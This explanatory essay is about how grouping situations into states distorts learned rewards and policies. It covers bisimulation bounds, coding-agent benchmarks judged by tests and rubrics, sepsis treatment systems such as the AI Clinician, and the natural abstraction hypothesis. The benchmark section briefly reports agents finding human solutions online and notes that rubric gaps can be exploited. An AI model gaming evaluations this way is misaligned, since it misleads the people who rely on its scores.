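κ_P measures the worst-case overlap between the possible next states when the same action is taken from two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). When the condition holds, the expected error in the belief is at most 1 / (1 − α) times the error that the faulty model can add in one step, or ten times that error if α = 0.9.

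The condition is easier to meet when the current state soon stops depending on earlier ones, because old mistakes then stop mattering. If observations nearly identify the state, the overlap between next states, κ_P, has to be above about 0.75. A cup stays where it is, whether in a closed cupboard or on the table, so the overlap between the two next states is zero and the condition fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a belief reward may still work well for the cupboard, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, even though memory would be especially useful there.

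A belief is also limited by the available evidence, and a better model can't remove that limit. If the robot's cameras never showed whether the cup was cracked, cracked and intact cups lead to the same belief and the same reward.

### A test suite puts every passing program in one cell

For AI agents that write software, the evidence is often a set of automated tests that run the program and check the result. Ten tests can produce at most 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, and a reward that requires all ten to pass groups these into two cells. Every program that passes all ten is in the same cell, whether it is clear and well documented or barely readable.

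METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how varied that cell can be. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It couldn't see the tests, which the projects' own developers had written. About 38% of its attempts passed them. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts in detail, and none was good enough to merge, meaning to add to the project, without further work. (Merging in this sense has nothing to do with merging states.)

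| Problem found in review | Passed the tests (4 attempts) | Failed the tests (11 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

The percentages are rough because only four attempts passed. Still, the tests separated attempts mainly by whether the code worked, and the other problems were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones. Training on such tests would give an agent little reason to fix those problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing attempt, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers spent on a task.

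In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades by tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to account for this inconsistency. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score.

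Some of the rejected changes were only badly written. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the problem, and more thorough tests could catch many of those. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

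Tests can also put good programs in the wrong cell. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%. Other tests require details that the instructions don't mention, such as a particular way of building the feature, and so group correct programs with broken ones. An agent trained on these tests would have to guess the details, and would learn nothing from writing a correct program another way.

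### What a written rubric adds

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. It divides programs more finely than a single pass or fail, and it can cover qualities that don't show when the program runs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

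One task asks the agent to write a function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings several lines long, the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly. Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish them. They would behave differently only if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings. The rubric does distinguish them, and the model's version fails.

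Other criteria check whether the agent changed files unnecessarily, or whether the tests it wrote fail on the original, faulty code, as useful tests should. A language model grades qualities such as readability. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet to get any credit.

The rules can also cover how the agent reached its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a score of zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution on the internet. A copied program and an independently written one can be identical, so a grader that has only the finished code could not apply this rule. METR had the same problem in 2025, when its agent found the human solution online in several runs. METR excluded those runs by hand.

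The latest results leave room for improvement on both of the newer benchmarks:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 63.7% |

The FrontierCode figures come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), and the last column comes from Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026). All are average rubric scores, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the solutions. Scores are lower on version 2.0 partly because the criteria are stricter, but the tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. New tasks and criteria can also change how models rank. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, behind three models it had beaten before.

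### What a rubric still misses

A rubric is another feature list, and two programs that meet the same criteria get the same score. If no criterion covers memory use, for example, a program that wastes memory can score as well as one that doesn't. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers have to cover everything that matters, or models can exploit the gaps. They ask each task's author to act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with a bad solution, then to write a good solution in an unusual way and check that it doesn't fail. Pigott includes similar checks in nearly half of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, testing whether the grader correctly classifies lazy, adversarial and alternative solutions. Such checks can reveal that a rubric wrongly treats different programs as equivalent only if the author thinks of an example.

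Blockers also give very different outcomes the same score. In FrontierCode, an excellent solution that fails one blocker scores zero, and so does a blank submission. This is reasonable for deciding what to merge, but as a training reward it would give an agent no credit for getting close. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. Human-written changes averaged about 90% on this rating, although maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the yes-or-no decision left out much of the maintainers' assessment.

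Those 68% also suggest that a rubric records one maintainer's standards on one occasion. Another maintainer might choose different blockers or weights, and the readability grade also depends on the grading model's own standard. In 2025, METR suggested that the gap between tests and human review would hinder progress less if language models could judge qualities such as readability well enough to provide a training reward. The grading model's encoder would then help determine which programs count as equally good.

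## What went wrong when sepsis patients were grouped into states?

Sepsis treatment is the best-measured case of an abstraction that merges situations calling for different actions. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and doctors still disagree about how to dose the main treatments. Researchers have trained several systems on hospital records to recommend doses, and measured how much the recommendations depend on how designers group patients. Because these studies use past records or simulated patients, they report doubtful recommendations rather than harm to patients.

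### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. A critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), describes the system's design. The designers divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour blocks, and a clustering algorithm assigned each block to one of 750 states. Each treatment has five dose levels, which gives 25 possible combinations. The reward is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if the patient dies.

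The clustering algorithm, k-means, starts from randomly placed centres, assigns each block to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its blocks and repeats. It groups blocks only by distance, so a difference that matters to a doctor can be outweighed by many that don't. Suppose each block has 47 independent measurements, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement adds about 2 to the squared distance between two typical blocks, for a total of about 94. If two patients differ only in blood pressure, by three standard deviations, their squared distance is 9, so k-means would probably put them in the same cell.

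The AI Clinician did not learn its reward from people. Its designers set the reward by hand, and it depends only on whether the patient lived, so the clusters could not blur it. The clusters were the policy's states. But the system also had to estimate the long-run value of each treatment a in each state s, and it could do so only in the form

Q(s, a) = q(φ(s), a).

This estimate is limited in the same way as a reward computed from φ, because it gives all patients in a cell the same value for a given treatment. Grouping the patients satisfied bisimulation's reward condition but could violate its transition condition, since patients in one cell might have different chances of recovery under the same treatment.

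Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' choices. In a separate set of hospital records, patients whose doses matched its recommendations had the lowest mortality. According to Jeter and colleagues, the designers built 500 versions of the model, each with newly constructed states, and chose the policy with the highest estimated value. Which patients shared a state therefore depended partly on a random starting point and that estimate. Even if all 500 policies were equally good, the highest of their estimates would typically be about three standard deviations above the average if the noise were independent, so testing on separate records was important.

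### Redrawing the clusters

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured how much the clusters affect the recommendations. They used k-means to sort four-hour blocks of 19,275 sepsis patients' records into 100 clusters, then trained a policy. They repeated the procedure four times with the same data but different starting points for the clusters. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time (±5 percentage points). With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14% (±2 points).

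Two policies that picked among 25 treatments uniformly at random would agree 4% of the time. The clusters therefore preserve some information, but a new starting point would usually change a patient's recommended dose.

These figures don't show how much worse one policy is than another, because a neighbouring dose level counts as a disagreement and many treatments may have almost the same value. With 100 clusters there are 2,500 combinations of cluster and treatment, and stays lasted 13 blocks on average, so each combination has about 100 blocks on average. With 750 clusters, that falls to about 13. About 21% of the patients died, and a mortality rate of that size estimated from 100 independent patients has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is enough to hide a modest difference between two treatments. Part of the instability may therefore come from scarce data.

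### How a mixed state favours too little treatment

Instability alone could push doses up or down, but *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault that pushes them down. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low even after fluids, receive more aggressive treatment and die more often. If a state mixes them with healthier patients, then in that state's records, the patients who received less treatment survived more often.

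An invented state with 1,000 patients shows how this works:

| Patients in the state | Received vasopressors | Received none |
|---|---|---|
| In shock (200) | 96 of 160 survived (60%) | 16 of 40 survived (40%) |
| Not in shock (800) | 36 of 40 survived (90%) | 684 of 760 survived (90%) |
| All together | 132 of 200 survived (66%) | 700 of 800 survived (87.5%) |

Vasopressors raise survival by 20 percentage points for patients in shock and make no difference to the others. But a system given only the bottom row estimates that they lower survival by 21.5 points, so it recommends withholding them from everyone in this state. It predicts that survival will rise from the current 83.2% to 87.5%. If vasopressors work as the upper rows suggest, survival will instead fall to 80%, because only 80 of the 200 patients in shock will live, compared with 112 under the doctors' care.

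More records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Liu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each recommendation by resampling the patients 100 times and retraining. They acknowledge that resampling captures random variation but cannot detect bias in the data.

### Merging, confounding and scarce data

In this example, the merge causes undertreatment only because doctors acted on a difference that φ had dropped. If they had given vasopressors to a random half of the patients, survival would have been 84% with the drug and 80% without it, and the system would have recommended vasopressors for the whole state. The drug would have been needless for the 800 patients who weren't in shock, but it would have helped the other 200.

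A confounder is a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Here the confounder, shock, is in the records, so an engineer can fix the problem by drawing the clusters differently. But if a doctor gives more vasopressor because a patient looks grey and clammy, and nobody records the patient's appearance, the same bias arises under every clustering, even if φ merges no two records. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder, so clinicians have to judge whether something important is missing.

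Scarce data can lead a policy to undertreat patients even without merging or confounding. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while almost no records showed what happened without it. The algorithm therefore favoured an option with hardly any evidence against it. Suppose only two patients in a state went untreated and each had a 40% chance of surviving. There is a 16% chance that both survived, which would make no treatment look perfect. If all 750 states were like this, no treatment would look perfect in about 120 of them.

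Finer clusters reduce the merging of dissimilar patients but leave fewer patients for each estimate, while coarser clusters do the reverse. Changing the cluster size does not add measurements that nobody took.

The list of available actions can also distort recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues trained a system whose only choice was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared once the system could also recommend fluids and vasopressors.

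### Clusters based on treatment and outcome

Liu and colleagues transformed the measurements before clustering to separate patients who need different care. They used canonical correlation analysis, which takes two lists of variables, x and y, and finds weights u and v that make the correlation between u · x and v · y as high as possible. It then finds more pairs of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

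Here the list x held a patient's measurements and the doses from the previous 12 hours. The recent doses matter because two patients can have the same blood pressure even though only one needs a drug to maintain it. The list y held the doctor's next treatment, whether the patient eventually died, and whether they had sepsis or septic shock at the time. The researchers kept the five strongest weighted sums of x and ran k-means on them to form 200 states.

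Including the doctor's treatment in y addresses the bias directly. If doctors treat all the patients in a state alike, treatment no longer depends on a difference hidden within the state, and comparing treated with untreated patients becomes fairer. With this change, patients in shock shared states with other patients less often than with ordinary k-means. In the 15 states with the most shock patients, the gap between the two groups' median vasopressor doses was also much smaller.

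This is good evidence that the new states are less mixed, but weaker evidence that they lead to better treatment. The analysis selected measurements for their correlation with doses and shock, so some improvement on those criteria was likely. The definition of septic shock also requires vasopressor treatment, so recent doses help to identify it. The comparison covers which patients share a state, not how far the repair changed the recommended doses.

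The repair also appears to have been incomplete. Liu and colleagues say that some mixing remains. Even with the new states, they found no significant difference in value between the doctors' treatment and a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluids. This could be because doctors give many mild cases more fluid than they need, as the paper suggests elsewhere, but unrecorded differences in severity could produce the same result.

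The repair also lets past doctors' decisions partly shape φ, because it favours distinctions that those doctors already acted on. If they routinely overlooked a warning sign, it could enter the states only through its link with death.

### A policy of giving no drugs

Jeter and colleagues noticed a similar result in the AI Clinician's own evaluation. In most of the 500 versions of the model, a policy of never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. They saw this as a sign that something was wrong with the states, the evaluation or both.

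The evaluation used importance sampling, which estimates how a new policy would perform by reweighting the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. Each patient's weight is the product, over all time steps, of

P(new policy chooses the treatment given) / P(doctors choose the treatment given).

A patient whose doctors did something the new policy would never do gets a weight of zero, which can leave very few patients with any weight. If a policy allows only one treatment per state and doctors chose that treatment half the time, about 1 in 16,384 patients with 14 blocks would match the policy throughout.

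Only patients who received no drugs count towards the no-drug policy's score, and they are mostly the healthiest. The AI Clinician's developers gave this explanation in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), but they reject the suggestion that the same bias explains their system's high score. On average, the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommends low doses of vasopressor for more patients. The developers argue that if a bias towards untreated patients had dominated, the system would mostly have recommended giving nothing.

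That is a strong reply to the claim that the AI Clinician undertreats patients in general. It doesn't rule out undertreatment of the sickest patients, which a higher average dose could hide. The evaluation could also favour the system because it relies on patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations, and those patients may have been healthier in ways nobody recorded.

Using the clustered model to evaluate its own policy is no safer. Gottesman and colleagues tried this with 750 clusters, a reward of ±100 and a discount factor of 0.95. The doctors' policy was worth about 30. The model's estimate for its own policy was about 70, even though saving every patient would be worth only about 50 for a stay of average length.

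Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the 750-state model fits real patients. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and an average stay of 14.51 blocks, against 14.42. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under existing care. But the mixed state in the invented example would pass the same test. Its pooled figures give exactly the right survival rate of 83.2% as long as doctors keep treating patients as before, and the error appears only when the policy changes.

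Jeter and colleagues tried to recreate the AI Clinician and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that the recreation used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They add that one unusual patient proves little, especially as the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. Both objections are fair, so the example shows that this kind of method can produce an alarming recommendation, but not that the AI Clinician would have made it.

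Komorowski and colleagues also guarded against scarce data by allowing only treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. They say the system was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients.

### Survival or blood pressure?

The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues argue that a reward based only on survival prevents the system from learning how doses affect blood pressure, which doctors try to correct within hours. Komorowski and colleagues answer that survival is what matters to patients, and that some treatments that improved short-term measurements in trials reduced survival. A reward for normal blood pressure would give the same score to a recovering patient and one whose organs are failing if their blood pressure was the same.

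Liu and colleagues tried a compromise in which the system learns part of its reward from data. They trained a model to predict a patient's risk of death, z, from the recorded measurements. Each four-hour block that doesn't end in death or discharge then earns

r = z(at the start) − z(at the end),

so a fall in predicted risk from 30% to 22% earns 0.08. Discharge still earns +1 and death −1.

In 85% of comparisons, the model assigns a higher risk to a record from a patient who died than to one from a patient who lived. It predicts deaths better than the standard severity score. But at the threshold the researchers chose, only about a third of the records it flagged came from patients who died.

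Adding this index reduced the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 millilitres per block. The share of doctors' decisions that the system rated significantly worse than its own recommendation fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Liu and colleagues take this closer agreement as a sign that the index resembles what doctors are trying to achieve. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that patients would do better.

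A learned reward like this has its own abstraction and changes the system's objective. Without discounting, the block rewards add up to the first predicted risk minus the last. If two patients start at the same risk and leave hospital alive, the total reward is therefore 0.25 higher for a patient with a final risk of 5% than for one with a final risk of 30%.

The index could also introduce confounding. According to the paper, it uses the same inputs as the states, which include recent doses. Because doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, the model may have learned that a recent dose predicts death. Giving the drug could then lower the reward even when it helps. Recommendations for vasopressors became less common overall for patients with sepsis and septic shock after the researchers added the index, but they didn't test whether confounding was the reason.

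### What a four-hour block hides

Dividing a patient's stay into four-hour blocks merges different moments before any clustering begins. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, who then receives a vasopressor and recovers, all within one block. The block's summary can show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, which would teach the system to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise between the available data and the need to capture sudden changes.

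The best evidence on this point comes from diabetes. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, first examined records of intensive-care patients on insulin. When a nurse or doctor measured blood glucose and then adjusted the insulin within the same block of time, dividing the records into blocks reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of cases, so the glucose reading that had prompted the adjustment looked like its result.

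They then trained three algorithms on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and tested the resulting policies in the simulator. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the simulated clinician that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original timings. Evaluation on the blocked data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, so it didn't reveal the poor performance.

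Frost and colleagues could test each policy on new simulated patients, so they could measure harm that the sepsis studies can only infer. The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis, because the simulated decisions came at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The researchers also note that their simpler simulation may be more sensitive to lost information.

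### Sepsis research in 2025 and 2026

Most sepsis studies still use four-hour blocks, according to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026), which compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Clustering also remains in use. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses k-means for one of its sepsis policies, as the AI Clinician did, and *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) clusters patients into risk groups before training.

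Other researchers have replaced the clusters with neural encoders. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, noted that earlier sepsis researchers who used such encoders had not justified their choice of representation. They trained seven kinds of encoder to predict a patient's next measurements. When trained only on this task, the encoders produced representations that didn't correlate with standard scores of how ill a patient is. Training them to match those scores as well fixed this but usually made their predictions slightly worse. An encoder can therefore predict measurements well without clearly representing the severity that doctors act on.

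Unstable training is another problem. In *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao (2025) trained one kind of encoder to match severity scores. The resulting policy had an estimated return above 0.9 when training was stable and about zero when it was not. This resembles k-means' sensitivity to its starting points, although the return estimates again come from past records. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025) obtained promising results with encoders based on graphs of patient data, but stressed that learning a good representation in this field is complex.

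Learned treatment policies are rarely tested on real patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained a policy on existing records. Of these, 45 evaluated the policy only on past data, and three ran a prospective trial with people. A registry entry from February 2023, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a planned observational study that would run the AI Clinician in real time with 64 participants. The entry lists the study's status as unknown.

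Doctors may follow such a system's advice before anyone has shown that it helps. The AI Clinician's developers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a computer (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). Seeing the system's suggestion significantly changed the doses they chose. A simple explanation of which measurements had mattered made no further difference, so it gave little protection against a bad suggestion.

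A recent trial shows why associations in past records need testing. A reinforcement-learning rule trained on hospital records recommended starting vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor, earlier and more often than doctors did. In the records, patients whose treatment matched the rule were less likely to die. The trial then randomised 3,959 adults with septic shock to earlier or later vasopressin and found no significant difference in survival (Europa Press, *Sepsis*, 2026). It didn't test the rule itself. It compared two fixed thresholds for starting the drug, according to its registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, whereas a learned rule can choose different times for different patients. Earlier vasopressin might still help some patients and harm others, but showing this would require a trial designed to distinguish those patients.

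## Is there a correct way to divide states that nobody has to choose?

In the cases so far, the division of states came from an engineer, a training objective, a sensor or the random starting point of k-means. If the world favoured one division, any capable learner might find it, and nobody would have to choose. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the best-known claim that this is at least partly true. An opposing view from philosophy is that a division of possibilities already contains values, so knowledge of the world can't settle which division is correct. The dispute matters because tests for whether states can be safely merged need the reward in advance, but the reward is learned on states that have already been merged. A division fixed by the world would remove this circularity.

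### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the hypothesis. As Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, states it, it combines three claims:

- For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- These compact summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use.
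- Many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on its surroundings usually takes only its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth attributes this to chaos. Small uncertainties about the molecules grow until their starting positions are useless for prediction, and only conserved quantities such as total energy remain informative. A learner outside the box therefore has little reason to represent anything else.

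In replies to readers, Wentworth suggests that different minds may use different concepts. People on a tropical island may never use the concept of snow, and an alien indifferent to everything on Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. He thinks a mind's values help determine which abstractions it uses but don't affect which ones are available. He also expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that two people won't have concepts of snow that are almost but not quite the same. He compares this to a scatter of points in six clumps. Different algorithms may find six groups, three or two, but not a continuous range of groupings in between.

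Even if this is right, a reward designer still has to choose how finely to divide states, because a reward built on two groups can't express differences that six would preserve. People also have to set boundaries on continuous scales. The distance between a cup and a person may be a natural quantity, but no law of physics makes 30 centimetres too close.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

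*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about translation between minds. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent's value is known. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines it. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent.

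If X₁ is the first 500 rolls of a die with an unknown bias and X₂ is the next 500, the two halves are independent given the bias, and each gives nearly the same estimate of it. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent. Bob's latent has to contain this information because it is part of what the two halves have in common. The guarantee fails without redundancy, because if only the first half determined Alice's latent, Bob could use the second half as his, and hers would not be a function of it.

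The theorem allows for small errors. In a worked example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the same median.

These conditions are hard for a learned reward to meet. Alice and Bob must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Bob's latent must also mediate, and it might not if his encoder kept only what mattered for delivering coffee. Redundancy excludes facts that leave evidence in only one place. The temperature of a well-stirred cup of coffee is natural because it can be measured from any spoonful. A hairline crack that can be detected from only one side of the cup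 is not natural, but the person drinking the coffee may care about both the temperature and the crack.

### Do different goals call for the same information?

The essay *Natural Abstraction* (2023) asks when agents with limited capacity and different goals would want to keep the same information. In its model, an encoder sends one of a limited number of messages about the world's state x. The agent sees only the message, chooses an action a and receives utility U(x, a). If the encoder isn't random, it is a state abstraction with one cell per message. Each agent prefers the encoder that lets it achieve the highest expected utility.

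If U can be anything, agents agree on very little. Any division is best for some goal, such as one that gives each cell its own correct action, worth 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that one division is at least as good as another for every goal only if it separates all the states that the other separates. If each division separates states that the other merges, the first is better for some goals and the second for others.

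More agreement is possible when the agents share a world and care only about outcomes. In one example, each state has two parts, one with four possible values and one with five. Each action depends on one of the parts and produces a chosen outcome only if that part has a particular value. Actions that depend on the four-valued part also fail 1% of the time. If the encoder can send four different messages, every agent does best when it reports the four-valued part, whatever outcome the agent wants. With a fifth message, they all do best when it reports the five-valued part. Knowing one part gives no information about the other, so adding one message changes the best division to an unrelated one for every agent.

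In a similar world, all the agents agree on the best division when they have 4 messages, disagree with between 5 and 13, and agree again at 14. Agreement among minds of similar capacity therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with a more capable one, though these worlds are artificial and the essay doesn't establish how often real environments behave this way. The essay proves only a weak form of the hypothesis, that some abstractions suit more goals than others. It acknowledges that practical use would require a stronger result, such as most agents settling on a small number of abstractions.

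Wentworth partly answers the problem of capacity. People can refer to and reason about the DNA sequences typical of a kind of tree without holding them in their heads. A small mind and a large one might therefore share a concept that only the large one could write out in full.

### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that learners often converge but offers a different explanation, by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move efficiently through water, but also because both inherited a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water and look very different. Two networks may likewise share a concept because they have similar data, objectives or designs, and may stop sharing it when one of these changes.

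In the essay's main example, image classification, learning a human-like concept depended on a design decision as well as on the images. Classifiers usually match people's judgments about which ordinary photographs show an apple, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions, the changes that still caused errors made sense to people. For instance, when an image of a cloud was altered so that a classifier would label it a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white areas became snow.

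Likewise, a reward model's concept of a good answer could match a person's on every training example but differ on the answer the model scores highest.

### Savage's small worlds and Jeffrey's partitions

Decision theorists faced a version of this question long before machine learning. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage described rational choice in terms of states of the world and the consequences of acts. Nobody can consider every detail, so people use what he called a small world, in which each state is a group of more detailed states. In one example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Two states, good and rotten, are enough for this decision, but they leave out everything else, including whether a guest is allergic to eggs.

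Savage could offer no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. A person's preferences can satisfy all of Savage's axioms within a small world and still imply probabilities that conflict with those implied by a more detailed one, so consistency doesn't reveal a bad choice.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), seems to make the choice unimportant. The desirability of a possibility A is

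des(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) · des(Aᵢ),

for any way of splitting A into separate cases Aᵢ. Because every split gives the same answer, the theory is called partition invariant. The earlier cell, with a 95% chance of a state worth 2 and a 5% chance of one worth −8, has a desirability of 1.5 however finely someone describes it.

Jeffrey's partition invariance doesn't carry over to a learned reward. His agent has a probability and a desirability for each finer case within a cell, so it can revise the cell's value when a new policy changes how often each case occurs. A reward learned on the merged cell can't be revised this way because it doesn't distinguish the cases. Partition invariance holds for an agent that can keep track of every case, but such an agent wouldn't need an abstraction.

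### Which outcomes may count as different?

A finer description isn't always a more rational one. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form an irrational cycle. Maurice can answer that staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a different outcome from staying at home out of cowardice. If the two count as separate outcomes, the cycle disappears.

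If people could always split outcomes like this, no pattern of choices would ever be inconsistent. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Somebody then has to make a value judgement about whether cowardice is a good enough reason. On this view there can be a correct division, but physical facts alone can't identify it.

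### Masha's meat and dairy

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that for agents with limited time and memory, how they divide possibilities can be part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household that kept meat and dairy separate. Masha is now an atheist who rejects the rule, and her conscious thoughts and feelings fit her secular life. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked whether to have something spicy instead, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values part of her former life, and that this value remains in how she divides her options.

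The argument starts from evidence that people's divisions have sources other than their current aims. Some divisions are common to nearly everyone, such as the one between events indoors and outdoors. Others vary with language. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Some divisions come from a person's own past, as Masha's does. Aronowitz infers that a person's divisions contain information about values that their current explicit values would not reveal, and that this information has causes we can understand.

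The main objection is that a division merely reflects explicit values and beliefs. A designer who knows what a robot is for can look for the division c with the highest

expected reward of the best plan made with c − cost of using c.

A robot needs to represent the height of a maze's hedges if it trims them, but it can use a flat map if it only has to get out. Anyone who knew the robot's reward, its mazes and how much computation it requires could work out a suitable division. That division would then add nothing to an account of what the robot values, and Masha's division would simply be out of date.

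Aronowitz accepts this for the maze robot but not for people. Masha's division came from her old values and conflicts with her new ones, so nobody could derive it from the new ones. It may also be sensible for her to keep it, because working out a new division after every change of mind would take effort, and she would have to fit what she already knows into it. A division that changes slowly also gives her some protection against rash changes in her values. Aronowitz therefore describes Masha as ambivalent. She can resolve the conflict by changing how she plans, reconsidering her explicit values, or doing some of each.

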